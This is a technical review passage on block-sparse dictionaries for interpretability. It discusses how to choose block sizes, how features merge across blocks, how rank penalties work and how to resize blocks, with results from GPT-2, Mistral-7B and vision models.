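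| Loops per full rotation | Share of variance | Directions needed so far | Total variance so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.9% | 2 | 58.9% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 4 | 77.2% |
| 3 | 12.0% | 6 | 89.2% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 8 | 96.4% |

If the variance in each plane is split evenly between its two directions, the stable rank is about 3.4. A block of size 3 would capture 68% of the variance and one of size 4 would capture 77%. Capturing 89% takes six directions. The higher frequencies are real structure in this feature, and choosing a block size from the stable rank would cut some of it off. When Fel and colleagues replaced everything except the first frequency with random noise of the same total strength, the second and third frequencies each received only 0.04% of the variance.

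Splitting a feature across blocks can lower the count further. If two blocks each represent a perpendicular part of a six-dimensional feature, both may have a stable rank of 3 or less. The average is taken over blocks, so it describes features only if each feature has its own block. Like PCA with centring, the measurement also misses any direction in which a block's contribution is constant whenever the block is active.

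An average of 3 could also come from features with different dimensions. A mixture of lines, planes and three-dimensional features would fit the data. If half the features had one dimension and half had five, a block size of 3 would suit none of them, but such a wide spread seems unlikely judging by stable rank, which was below 4 for most blocks. Blocks of size 2 to 4 are therefore a reasonable default for compact descriptions of these image models, but the evidence doesn't establish that their features have three dimensions.

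### No equivalent sweep on language models

No published study appears to have used description length to compare block sizes on a language model. Fel and colleagues suspect that block dictionaries applied directly to language would fit poorly, because its structure may be hierarchical or extend over time, but their experiments don't test this.

The closest result comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who trained block dictionaries on GPT-2 and compared block sizes of 6 and 2. They measured absorption, which occurs when a feature's main units are weak or inactive and other units represent it instead.

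| Test | Block size 6 | Block size 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Families of words, such as weekdays and colours | 23.9% | 43.4% |
| First letter of a word | 11.3% | 13.9% |

For the word families, size 2 was hardly better than the best SAE, which had an absorption of 46.4%. This suggests that two directions are too few for many such families in GPT-2. But the family test scores the contribution of a whole block, so a larger block can score better simply because it holds more of the signal. The two sizes differed much less on the first-letter test, which scores single coordinates. Absorption also doesn't penalize unnecessary directions, so it can show that blocks are too small but can't identify the best size.

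The curves measured in language models are another reason not to adopt a block size of 3 from vision. The weekday circle's main plane has two directions, but the character-count curve needs about six and the fitted curve for numbers needs nine. These examples are few and hand-picked, and a typical feature could still be a single direction. A description-length sweep over block sizes would need only trained block dictionaries, held-out activations and a permitted error, which could be based on how rounding affects the model's next-word predictions.

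## What happens when a feature gets too many dimensions

If a block has more directions than its feature needs, training can use the spare ones to represent other features. The block then represents several unrelated variables, which is called merging. The losses for block dictionaries don't discourage merging, because they limit the number of active blocks but not what each block contains.

Suppose a block of size 3 holds three straight features, for French text, questions and mentions of money. On a French question about money, the merged block counts as one block toward the limit on active blocks, whereas three separate blocks would count as three. The dictionary can use the other two for something else, which lowers the reconstruction error. Even if the three features never occur together, merging them doesn't increase the error, because the block's three directions can represent each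 feature exactly.

In the orthonormal variant, every direction has length 1, so a block can't set a spare direction to zero. Other block dictionaries can, but don't necessarily. In a synthetic test with known features, Dalili and Mahdavi found that blocks matched to one-dimensional features had an effective rank of 7.1 when there was no penalty on rank. The spare directions were therefore in use, but we can't tell from the effective rank what they contained.

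### Merging in synthetic data

Each synthetic activation in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* again combines four features from a set of 128, of which half are line segments and half are curved shapes. The dictionary has 256 orthonormal blocks of size 3, enough for two per feature, so features don't have to share blocks. But a line segment needs only one direction, so a block that represents one segment has two more dimensions than it needs.

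A single block sometimes explained up to three line segments. The paper attributes this to the uniform block size but doesn't report how often it happened. Mixing block sizes did not solve the problem in training.

Recovery scores can easily be high even when a block has merged several features. Suppose one block contains segments A, B and C. About 95% of the samples that contain A contain neither B nor C, so the block's output nearly always matches A's contribution, and a score computed on those samples is high. The merging is easier to detect from when the block fires. Because it also fires for B and C, its firing has a correlation of only about 0.57 with the presence of A. In a language model, however, researchers don't know which features are present, so they can't run this check directly.

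Regrouping SAE units can merge features too. The same paper reports results for two methods that group units by their firing statistics. Their average $R^2$ values were 0.60 and 0.65 when features occurred independently, but 0.41 and 0.59 when some features tended to occur together, probably because units for different features then fire together and end up in one group. The block dictionary scored 0.77 on both data sets.

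### Features of two models in one block

A crosscoder is a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of two models from one shared code, which lets researchers compare what the models represent. In the block version, the code and the two reconstructions are

$$z = \Pi_k\bigl(x^A E^A + x^B E^B\bigr), \qquad \hat x^A = \sum_g z_g D_g^A, \qquad \hat x^B = \sum_g z_g D_g^B ,$$

where $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the two models' activations, $E^A$ and $E^B$ are the encoders, and $\Pi_k$ keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest norms.

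*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tested a block-sparse crosscoder on synthetic data with 64 features shared by models A and B, 32 found only in A and 32 found only in B. The crosscoder often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B into the same block. For example, a circle in A can use the first two coordinates of a size-3 block and a line in B the third. Each model's decoder uses only its own feature's coordinates, so the two features remain independent. An ordinary crosscoder has only one number per unit, and both decoders multiply their directions by it, so two features could share a unit only if they always occurred together with the same strength.

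To fix this, the paper divides the blocks into three pools, one shared and one private to each model, and sets the other model's decoder to zero in each private pool. This made collisions much rarer but did not eliminate them, probably because blocks in the shared pool still have two working decoders.

Collisions leave some doubt about which concepts real vision models share. The paper trained such a crosscoder on DINOv3 and CLIP and matched its blocks to those of dictionaries trained on each model alone. Of the CLIP blocks that had a match, 62% matched a block in the shared pool, compared with 26% for DINOv3. This may be because DINOv3 represents most of what CLIP does, but collisions would also put unrelated CLIP features in the shared pool. The crosscoder also recovered a smaller share of the CLIP blocks (53%) than of the DINOv3 blocks (82%).

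### A calendar block in GPT-2

Merging is harder to recognise in a language model. Dalili and Mahdavi found a block of size 6 in GPT-2 that responds to days, months, years and seasons. When they applied PCA to the block's coordinates at these words in web text, the four categories occupied distinct regions.

Six directions seem few for this content. Capturing 90% of the variance took 14 components for raw activations on controlled prompts with calendar words, and 10 for a separate sample of calendar components reconstructed by an SAE. Neither figure is the dimension of a calendar feature, because raw activations also vary with the rest of the sentence and the reconstruction lacks whatever the SAE missed.

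The block could hold a single feature that represents calendar time in general, with "December" and "winter" close together. An early version of the paper tested a similar idea by fitting a linear map from the twelve months' average coordinates to evenly spaced points on a circle, then checking whether the seasons appeared in order. But each season's position was the average of its three months, so a good fit to the months guarantees the order of the seasons. The fit is also weak evidence, because a linear map from six coordinates can reproduce about half the variance of such a circle even if the months are placed at random.

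Alternatively, the block could hold several merged features. Engels and colleagues found separate circles for weekdays, months and years in the same layer of GPT-2. Three circles in separate planes would use all six directions, leaving none for the seasons or for each feature's strength. The circles could share directions, though, because a single word doesn't name both a weekday and a month. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, parts that never occur together are separate features, even if they share a subspace.

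The block could also be too small for its content, with other blocks representing the rest. Single blocks averaged 86.2% on Dalili and Mahdavi's test of predicting which member of a word family is present, so some of the information was either missing from the blocks or not linearly readable.

The three explanations predict different results in further tests:

| What the block holds | New training runs | Calendar information outside the block | Changing only the month |
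|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar feature | Days and months share a block again | Little | Also shifts predictions about days |
| Several merged features | Days and months often get separate blocks | Little | Doesn't affect predictions about days |
| Part of a larger feature | No clear prediction | A lot, but less with larger blocks | No clear prediction |

Results from Mistral-7B, where the blocks had eight directions, suggest that months and weekdays are separate features. Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of the activation that lay in the subspace of the best month-detecting block, and the model's total probability for month names fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing the weekday block's subspace instead left it at 84.7%. If GPT-2 also represents months and weekdays as separate features, its calendar block merges them. But GPT-2 is much smaller, and its block could both merge features and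 be too small for them. The remaining 40.9% also suggests that one block doesn't hold all of Mistral's information about an upcoming month.

### Coordinates inside a block have no fixed meaning

One might hope to separate merged features by reading a block's coordinates one at a time. This doesn't work, because the axes inside a block are fixed only up to rotation. For any rotation $Q$,

$$z_g D_g = (z_g Q^\top)(Q D_g) .$$

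Neither the reconstruction nor the choice of active blocks changes.

Suppose a block of size 2 contains two perpendicular line features, and its axes are at 45° to both. One feature at strength 1 then has coordinates (0.71, 0.71), and the other has (−0.71, 0.71), so each coordinate responds to both features. Setting the first coordinate to zero removes half the squared length of each feature and isolates neither. The first-letter absorption test scores single coordinates, so its results for blocks depend partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

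Fel and colleagues apply PCA to a block's contributions and use the principal components as axes instead of the learned ones. For images, they show the first three coordinates as red, green and blue, so a patch's colour indicates its position on the manifold. PCA orders the variation within one feature well, but it can't reliably separate merged features. If the two line features in the example are independent and vary equally, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so the principal components are as arbitrary as the learned axes. A method that looks for statistically independent coordinates could do better.

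Arbitrary axes also complicate a result that seems to show that extra dimensions do harm. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) studied how four language models represent concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something perceptible. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation for abstract nouns from the average for concrete nouns, then extracted the main directions of these differences across layers. From the middle layers on, the strongest direction separated literal from figurative uses of the same noun with an AUROC of about 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen literal use had about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen figurative one. Widening the subspace to two, three or four directions lowered the separation, and they conclude that the models compress concreteness into one direction.

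But their score is the plain average of the coordinates. If the first coordinate alone gives an AUROC of 0.90 and the others contain only independent noise of equal variance, averaging lowers it to 0.82 with two directions and 0.74 with four. The wider subspace still contains the first direction, so a classifier with learned weights could ignore the noise. On all six figurative-language data sets they tested, a trained classifier with access to all coordinates beat the single direction. The experiment therefore shows that averaging over extra coordinates weakens a signal, but it doesn't show that the feature has only one dimension.

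Extra directions can do similar harm in a block dictionary, which selects blocks by their norms. Suppose each coordinate contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, and an active feature adds 3 along one direction. The feature raises the average squared norm by 9 at any block size. When the feature is absent, the standard deviation of the squared norm is 1.4 for a block of size 1 and 5.7 for one of size 16. The larger block is therefore more likely to fire on noise or to miss a weak feature.

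### Spare directions that reveal structure

Some directions that look unnecessary are part of the feature. The clearest example is the size-16 curve block from InceptionV1. Its first three frequencies, which make one, two and three loops per rotation, account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance.

The higher frequencies are also meaningful. The second is the same for a curve and its 180° rotation, so it represents orientation without direction, and the third repeats every 120°. Earlier researchers had noticed that some curve-detecting neurons respond the same way after a 180° turn, which Fel and colleagues attribute to the second frequency. A two-dimensional block could have captured the circle but not the second frequency, which a dictionary of such blocks would probably have put in a separate unit.

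A small block would also make steering less accurate. To change a curve's orientation from 0° to 90°, the first frequency has to turn by 90°, the second by 180° and the third by 270°. If an analyst turns only the first, the squared error from the other two is

$$4 \times 18\% + 2 \times 12\% = 96\%$$

of the contribution's variance. The result is about as far from the correct point as a typical contribution is from the centre of the loop.

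In a merged block, the coordinates of different features can vary independently, whereas in this block a single variable, the angle, determines the position in every plane. But the experiment varied only the orientation of synthetic curves, so it couldn't detect unrelated features that other images might activate in the same block.

### Effects on labels, ablation and steering

The consequences depend on what the extra directions contain:

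| Case | Label | Ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several merged features | Names one feature or a vague mixture | Removes all of them | May introduce an unintended concept |
| Features of two models in one block | Suggests a shared concept | Removes a different feature from each model | The same change to the code has unrelated effects |
| Calendar block that is too small | Can be correct but incomplete | Leaves part of the feature in place | Moves only part of the feature |
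| Curve block with all its frequencies | One label covers every orientation | Removes the whole feature | Can follow the full loop |

Labels based on a block's strongest activations can hide merging. The early version of Dalili and Mahdavi's paper lists the five strongest examples for the GPT-2 calendar block, and all five contain a weekday. A reader who saw only those examples might label the block "weekdays" and miss that it also covers months, years and seasons.

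Automatic labelling was slightly less successful for blocks than for SAE units in GPT-2. Dalili and Mahdavi had a language model describe each unit and then use the description to predict which texts activate it. The predictions scored 83.2% for blocks and 86.3% to 88.4% for three types of SAE. They suggest that one description may not cover several related values. We can't tell a broad feature from a merged block by this score alone, since both are hard to describe briefly.

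*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) provides more direct evidence from DINOv3. Chang and Krutsylo trained dictionaries with 75 blocks and asked AI reviewers whether pairs of image regions that strongly activated a block shared a specific meaning, such as an object type, part or material. When the training loss included object labels, 67.9% of pairs did. A version that also used the labels to choose the blocks' starting directions, and adjusted the weight of the object losses during training, reached 93.4%. Block size is therefore not the only cause of mixed blocks. But some merging is hard to avoid with only 75 blocks for everything DINOv3 represents, so the 67.9% may be lower than it would be with a larger dictionary.

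If several features are merged into one, it is unclear which of them was responsible when an ablation changes the model's behaviour. Removing the calendar block from GPT-2 might impair its predictions about weekdays, but it could also remove information about months and years, which may matter in the same sentence. A narrower test would remove only the directions along which weekdays vary, then check whether predictions about months stay the same.

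To test steering, Dalili and Mahdavi added a vector from the month block to Mistral's activations, which raised the total probability of month names from 5.6% to 78.7%. A vector from the weekday block raised it to at most 8.3%. This is good evidence that the month block can promote months specifically. But the measure counts every month name equally, so it doesn't show whether the block can steer the model from March to April.

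The steering benchmark by Appapogu and colleagues uses two criteria that could help distinguish merged blocks from blocks that are too small. Exclusivity requires the text to be only about the target concept, and completeness requires it to cover the concept's full range. If the target is weekdays, a block that merges weekdays with months should fail on exclusivity, while a block that is too small should fail on completeness. For this test to work, the points sampled from the block would have to stay close to those that real text produces, because a point halfway between two merged features may represent neither.

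## Letting each feature set its own dimension

A single block size cannot match every feature when features differ in dimension. Dalili and Mahdavi measured the effect of this mismatch on synthetic activations, each combining four features of 1 to 16 dimensions. Their dictionary had blocks of size 8 and could activate four at a time, one per feature.

| Dimensions of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
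|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks used per feature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Variance explained | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

Reconstruction was best for features whose dimension matched the block size. Features with 12 or 16 dimensions took two blocks each, so an activation containing several of them needed more than the four blocks allowed. With blocks of size 16 and the same limit of four, the variance explained was at least 95.6% in every column, but a one-dimensional feature had 15 spare directions in its block.

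GPT-2 shows signs of the same conflict. With 30 active directions in total, blocks of size 2 had lower absorption than blocks of size 6 on the first-letter test (7.7% against 14.9%) but higher on families of words such as weekdays (19.3% against 7.9%). With more active directions, small blocks no longer consistently had lower absorption on the first-letter test, so the evidence that first letters need fewer directions than word families is weak.

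A dictionary could avoid the compromise by penalising each block for the directions it uses, by starting with blocks of several sizes, or by resizing its blocks after training.

### A penalty on rank

Dalili and Mahdavi call their block dictionaries Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders (SASA). SASA computes and selects blocks in the same way as the free variant of the block-sparse featurizers. It differs in its objective, which in the notation used above is

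$$\min_{E,D}\; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - \hat x_i\|_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_g \|E_g D_g\|_* .$$

The matrix $E_g D_g$ maps an activation to the contribution of block $g$, and its rank is the number of directions the block uses. Rank takes only whole-number values, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Training instead reduces the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$, the sum of the matrix's singular values, which changes gradually. Another training term makes rarely used blocks reconstruct what the active ones missed.

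The effect of the penalty is easiest to work out for one block. Take a principal direction of the activations the block receives, and let $m$ be its second moment, the average squared coordinate along it. Suppose the block reproduces a share $w$ of that coordinate. The direction then adds

$$(1-w)^2\, m + \lambda w$$

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w = 1 - \lambda/(2m)$. If $m$ is at most $\lambda/2$, this is zero or negative, and the best choice is $w = 0$. A direction therefore survives only if its second moment exceeds half the penalty.

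With a penalty of 0.2, the threshold is 0.1. For a block that is always active and has variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.05 around a mean of zero, two directions survive:

| Variance | Share reproduced, $w$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Kept |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Kept |
| 0.05 | 0 | Removed |

The penalty also shrinks the reconstruction along the directions it keeps, and more so along the weaker ones. This matters for curves whose finer structure lies in weak directions. In the InceptionV1 curve block, a feature of a vision model, the fourth frequency has about 3.6% of the variance along each of its two directions. If the total variance is 1 and the block is always active, a penalty of 0.04 keeps that frequency but reproduces only 44% of it, compared with 93% of the first frequency.

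Penalising the squared norms of the encoder and decoder weights has the same effect, because the smallest value of $\tfrac12(\|E_g\|^2 + \|D_g\|^2)$ over all factorisations of a given map $E_g D_g$ is the map's nuclear norm. Ordinary weight decay on both matrices therefore acts as a mild rank penalty. Neither penalty can remove a direction in the orthonormal variant, where the lengths are fixed.

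### Why rare features get fewer dimensions

The average in $m$ runs over all activations, including those on which the block is inactive. If a block is active on a share $p$ of activations and has second moment $v$ along some direction when active, then $m = pv$. The direction survives only if

$$v > \frac{\lambda}{2p} .$$

The next table shows the same feature at different frequencies. The penalty is still 0.2, and the feature's second moments when active are still 1, 0.5 and 0.05.

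| Share of activations with the feature | Second moments over all activations | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1, 0.5, 0.05 | 2 |
| 15% | 0.15, 0.075, 0.0075 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.05, 0.025, 0.0025 | 0 |

The feature has the same shape in all three rows. A fixed penalty therefore makes rare features look simpler than common ones, and differences in learned rank partly reflect differences in frequency. One could correct this by multiplying each block's penalty by its firing rate. The factor $p$ then cancels, and the threshold becomes $v > \lambda/2$ at any frequency. SASA's objective doesn't include this correction.

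### Splitting and merging under a rank penalty

An L1 penalty favours tiling, but the nuclear norm favours keeping a feature in one block. Suppose a circular feature of radius 1 is always active, one block can fire at a time, and the penalty is again 0.2. A single block has a second moment of 0.5 along each of its two directions, and its lowest possible loss is 0.36. If two blocks split the circle, one taking the points closer to the horizontal axis and the other those closer to the vertical axis, the loss is at least 0.53. Each block still receives points that vary in both directions, so it either incurs a penalty for both or leaves one unreconstructed.

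Dalili and Mahdavi prove the general result for a feature of constant length $t$ spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If the block size is at least $d$ and the penalty is below $t^2/d$, every global minimum uses a single block, whose map covers exactly the feature's subspace and drops any spare directions. The theorem covers only one noiseless feature with one active block, and it doesn't show that training reaches a global minimum.

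The theorem also doesn't address merging, because it involves only one feature. If two features never occur together and lie along perpendicular directions, placing them in one block gives the same reconstruction and the same sum of singular values as placing them in two, so the rank penalty doesn't favour either arrangement. If the features sometimes occur together, the dictionary can still gain by merging them. A rank penalty limits how many directions the dictionary uses without determining how those directions are grouped into features.

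### Learned ranks and known dimensions

Dalili and Mahdavi compared learned ranks with known feature dimensions on synthetic data. Each activation combined eight of 128 features, each with 1 to 8 dimensions, and the dictionary had 128 blocks of size 10. They defined a block's effective rank as the smallest number of singular values of its map whose squares add up to at least 90% of the sum of all the squared singular values.

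| True dimension | Effective rank without penalty | Effective rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 8.1 | 7.9 |

The penalty lowered the variance explained only slightly, from 98.3% to 97.2%, and reduced the effective rank much more for one-dimensional features than for eight-dimensional ones. Dalili and Mahdavi conclude that the blocks adapt to the dimension of their data. The larger reduction for one-dimensional features supports this, but a one-dimensional feature still had an effective rank above 4, so reading the rank as the dimension would overstate it by more than a factor of four.

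A stronger penalty would probably lower the rank further, but it would also remove weak directions that belong to larger features. The three extra directions could hold interference from other features or parts of features merged into the block. The penalty doesn't remove either if its second moment is large enough.

No one knows the true dimensions of GPT-2's features. For each of the 500 most active blocks, Dalili and Mahdavi found the directions that hold 90% of the output variance. They used these directions to measure overlap between blocks and don't report how many each block had. So the evidence that SASA finds the right dimension for each feature comes from synthetic data, which supports the claim only in part.

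### Results on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B

The language-model experiments instead test whether the whole method reconstructs activations well and reduces absorption. The GPT-2 dictionary had 2,048 blocks of size 6, and the Mistral dictionary had 4,096 blocks of size 8, with ten blocks active in each. The first version of the paper compared these dictionaries with SAEs that other researchers had trained on twice as many tokens.

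| | GPT-2, SAE | GPT-2, SASA | Mistral-7B, SAE | Mistral-7B, SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 300 million | 150 million | 1 billion | 500 million |
| Active directions | 60 | 60 | 285 | 80 |
| Variance explained | 99.1% | 98.8% | 96.7% | 98.6% |
| First-letter absorption | 37.2% | 6.6% | 24.0% | 18.3% |

SASA matched the GPT-2 SAE's reconstruction almost exactly and beat the Mistral SAE's with far fewer active directions. But the SAEs also differed from SASA in ways other than token budget. Dalili and Mahdavi trained a TopK SAE on GPT-2 with the same data and budget as SASA. The TopK SAE had 11.4% absorption, so much of the absorption gap in the table came from the choice of SAE.

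SASA's score has also risen. The current version of the paper reports first-letter absorption of roughly 11% to 16% for blocks of size 6, depending on the set of runs. The 15.9% figure is an average over six training runs that match the table's block size and 60 active directions. The low figure in the first version is therefore poor evidence that SASA has an advantage on this test. The result for word families is stronger, since absorption there was about half that of the best SAE. Neither result isolates the effect of the rank penalty, because SASA also differs from an SAE in using blocks.

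Halving the token budget would save considerable time. On Mistral-7B, collecting activations for a million tokens took about 197 seconds, while the forward and backward passes of an SAE took about 8 seconds. At that rate, collecting activations for 500 million tokens takes about 27 hours.

Dalili and Mahdavi also give a theoretical reason to expect that finding a feature's subspace takes fewer examples than tiling the feature with SAE directions. They prove that about $128\, d^2 (t/\varepsilon)^2 \log(2D/\delta)$ examples of a feature are enough to find its subspace within error $\varepsilon$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $\delta$ is the chance of failure. An SAE that tiles the feature with $N$ directions needs at least $N(\log N + \log(1/\delta))$ examples, or some tile may receive none.

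For an error of 10%, 4,096 coordinates and a 5% chance of failure, the first formula gives about 610,000 examples for a circle, and the second gives about 90. At six dimensions, the first gives 5.5 million and the second gives at least 4.5 million. The guarantee therefore shows an advantage only for features with more than six dimensions that fill their subspace. The first formula is a loose upper bound, and finding the plane of a circle surely takes far fewer examples in practice, but the theory doesn't explain a reduction in examples for features like the calendar circles.

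### Training with blocks of several sizes

A dictionary can also start with some small blocks instead of shrinking large ones. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tried this on its synthetic set of 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes, replacing the 256 blocks of size 3 with 128 blocks of size 1, 38 of size 2 and 90 of size 3. Half the features were segments and half the blocks had size 1, so the mix suited the data, but training still failed to match features to blocks of the right size under all four rules the paper tried.

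Selecting blocks by norm favoured the large ones, because a block with more directions usually has a longer coordinate vector. If the directions are random, the vector for a block of size 3 is about $\sqrt3$ times as long as the vector for a block of size 1. Most segments ended up in blocks of size 3, and the dictionary no longer represented the curved features properly.

Dividing each norm by the square root of the block size had the opposite effect. If a circle of radius 1 lies entirely within a block of size 3, the block's score is $1/\sqrt3$, or 0.58, at every point. A block of size 1 whose direction lies in the circle's plane scores $|\cos\theta|$, which is above 0.58 on 61% of the circle. The small block is therefore selected more often, although it captures only half the variance.

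The third rule subtracts a constant times the block size from the norm. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* reports only that this rule failed in a similar way. One likely difficulty is that the right constant depends on the feature's strength. With a constant of 0.2 per direction, the size-1 block in the example still scores higher on 59% of a circle of radius 1, but only on 26% of a circle of radius 5.

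The last attempt replaced the fixed number of active blocks with learned thresholds and a penalty on how many blocks fire. It failed too, and the paper gives no specific reason.

The paper calculated that the mixed dictionary would have reached a lower loss than the uniform one if each feature had been in the best available block, so the problem was training, not the mix of sizes. Once a feature settles into a block during the first passes through the data, moving it elsewhere raises the loss for a long time before lowering it, and gradient descent doesn't make such moves. A small block that rarely fires also gets little training signal, so it has little chance to become a better match.

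These are brief reports of failed attempts on one synthetic data set, with no scores for the individual rules. They are good evidence that simple changes to the selection rule aren't enough, but they don't show that mixed sizes are impossible to train.

### Tournament Top-K

The same paper found a way to undo one kind of early commitment. In 83 pairs of equal-sized blocks, the two blocks had split a feature between them. Both blocks in a pair began to specialise in the feature at about the third pass through the data. Their subspaces became more similar, then moved apart until they were nearly perpendicular. Each block trains only on the samples where it fires, which probably reinforces any small difference between them.

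For each activation, Tournament Top-K, the paper's selection rule, goes through the blocks from largest norm to smallest until it has accepted the permitted number. If a block's subspace overlaps with that of an already accepted block by more than 0.1, on a scale that counts only the directions the blocks use, the rule skips it and records a win for the accepted block. Otherwise it accepts the block.

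An overlap of 0.1 is weak evidence that two blocks share a feature. Early in training, many pairs that later settle on different features overlap that much, and the threshold identifies true splits only about a third of the time. The rule therefore starts after about 16 passes through the data, and its first decisions are reversible. Once it starts, two blocks that share a feature fire on different samples, and each has to learn to reconstruct the whole feature alone. Their overlap rises past 0.5, which pairs don't reach without the rule, and the block with more wins then keeps the feature permanently.

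The rule raises the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90% on synthetic data with correlated features by reducing splitting. It leaves every block at size 3, so a line segment still gets two spare directions. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* suggests that a similar intervention might make mixed sizes trainable but doesn't test this. The criterion for winning would have to change, since a size-3 block that contains a segment could easily collect more wins than the size-1 block that fits it.

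### Measuring blocks and resizing them

A researcher could also train with generous blocks of equal size, estimate how many directions each one needs, and then resize the blocks. This keeps blocks of different sizes from competing early in training. This procedure is a proposal that combines separate measurements and should count as untested on language models.

Each block's size has to be set by an estimate of the feature's span dimension. A correct TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension is 1 for both a circle and the InceptionV1 curve, but a linear block of size 1 would keep only half of the circle's variance and about 29% of the curve's. Intrinsic-dimension estimates would therefore make blocks too small for the curved features that motivate block dictionaries.

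To trim a block, one collects its contributions on held-out activations, finds their principal directions, and deletes the weak ones. The calculation should use second moments without subtracting the mean, because centring can hide a direction that the block needs.

The threshold for deletion could come from Bayesian statistics. Automatic relevance determination is an established method that gives every direction its own prior variance $a$ and chooses the value that makes the data most probable. Suppose a coordinate is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $a$, and noise adds variance $\sigma^2$. If the observed second moment is $s$, the best choice is

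$$a = \max(s - \sigma^2,\, 0) .$$

With second moments of 1, 0.5 and 0.05 and a noise variance of 0.1, the results are 0.9, 0.4 and 0, so two directions are kept. The best estimate of the noise-free coordinate multiplies the observed one by $1 - \sigma^2/s$, which is 0.9 and 0.8 for those two directions. These are the same factors as under the rank penalty, with the noise variance in place of $\lambda/2$. Here, though, $s$ is the second moment measured only while the block is active, so a rare feature keeps as many directions as a common one of the same shape.

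By contrast, the prior that Fel and colleagues use for block-sparse featurizers penalises whole blocks and doesn't remove individual directions from them. Relevance priors need an estimate of the noise, which is hard to obtain when much of the noise comes from other features.

Description length gives another threshold, which applies to each block separately. In the earlier example of a direction with variance $5\delta$ and an otherwise empty residual, including the direction saves about $2.3p$ bits per activation, before counting storage, if the block is active on a small share $p$ of activations. In a space with 768 coordinates, storing one more direction takes about 760 parameters, or 0.0001 bits per activation when spread over 100 million activations. Including the direction therefore shortens the total description if the feature occurs more than about once in 23,000 activations.

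Frequency matters much less here than under a fixed rank penalty, because a rare direction also needs fewer bits for its coordinates. But the right size for a block depends partly on what the rest of the dictionary leaves in the residual, so researchers have to remeasure it when other blocks change.

### Splitting and joining blocks

Trimming can't repair a block that contains several features, since all of their directions may be strong. Here it is useful to estimate intrinsic dimension as well as span dimension. If a block needs six directions but its contributions have intrinsic dimension 1, or 2 when strength varies, it may hold one curved feature. If three coordinates vary independently, the block probably holds features that belong in separate blocks.

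Even together, intrinsic dimension and span dimension can fail to distinguish one curved feature from several straight ones. Three straight features that never occur together trace three separate lines, which have intrinsic dimension 1 and span dimension 3, just as a helix does. The separability and mixture tests that Engels and colleagues applied to SAE groups could help tell these cases apart, but a researcher would also have to search over rotations, because the axes inside a block are arbitrary.

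Joining blocks requires finding those that share a feature, and overlap between their subspaces is an unreliable sign of this. Among the 500 most active SASA blocks in GPT-2, the largest cosine between directions in two blocks had a median of 0.131, and only 0.16% of pairs, about 200, exceeded 0.5. Few pairs are therefore near-duplicates, but features could still be split across blocks, since the split pairs in the synthetic experiment ended up nearly perpendicular. Those pairs did fire together more often than chance, which suggests using firing statistics such as the Ising couplings that Bhalla and colleagues fitted to SAE units. However, separate features that tend to occur together produce the same signal, and joining their blocks would merge them.

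It makes sense to join blocks before trimming them, because a direction that looks weak in one block may complete a feature in another. After resizing, the dictionary needs further training with the new block sizes fixed. The selection problem from the mixed-size experiment could return during this training. But each feature would start in a block that already fits it, and might stay there because of the same tendency not to move between blocks that spoiled the experiment.

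Measuring common features takes little compute. With 10 of 2,048 blocks active, an average GPT-2 block fires about 4,900 times in a million activations, which is plenty for estimating six directions. A block that fires once in 100,000 activations provides only ten examples per million. Collecting 1,000 examples would take 100 million activations, or about five and a half hours on Mistral-7B at the speed given above.

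### How the methods compare

| | Rank penalty | Mixed block sizes | Measure and resize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main assumption | Spare directions have small second moments | The researcher can choose a suitable mix of sizes, and training can match features to it | Trained blocks are close enough to features for their measurements to be meaningful |
| Extra cost | A matrix calculation for every block during training, and tuning of $\lambda$ | Little computation, but a new selection rule | Held-out activations, several tests per block and further training |
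| Typical failure | Too few directions for rare features, and spare directions left in small ones | Features stay in blocks of the wrong size | Wrong joins and splits, and poor estimates for rare features |
| Evidence | GPT-2 and Mistral-7B for the whole method, synthetic data for learned ranks | Synthetic data, all four rules unsuccessful | Separate measurements only |

The rank penalty is the only one of the three with results on language models, and it is easy to add to an existing block dictionary. The ranks it learns are not yet reliable estimates of dimension, so researchers should still measure the blocks' dimensions afterwards. Trimming is the safest form of resizing, because a researcher can delete a direction, check the effect on reconstruction and on the model's next-word predictions, and restore the direction if either gets noticeably worse. Joins and splits change what a block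 is supposed to represent, and a good reconstruction score is not enough to justify them.
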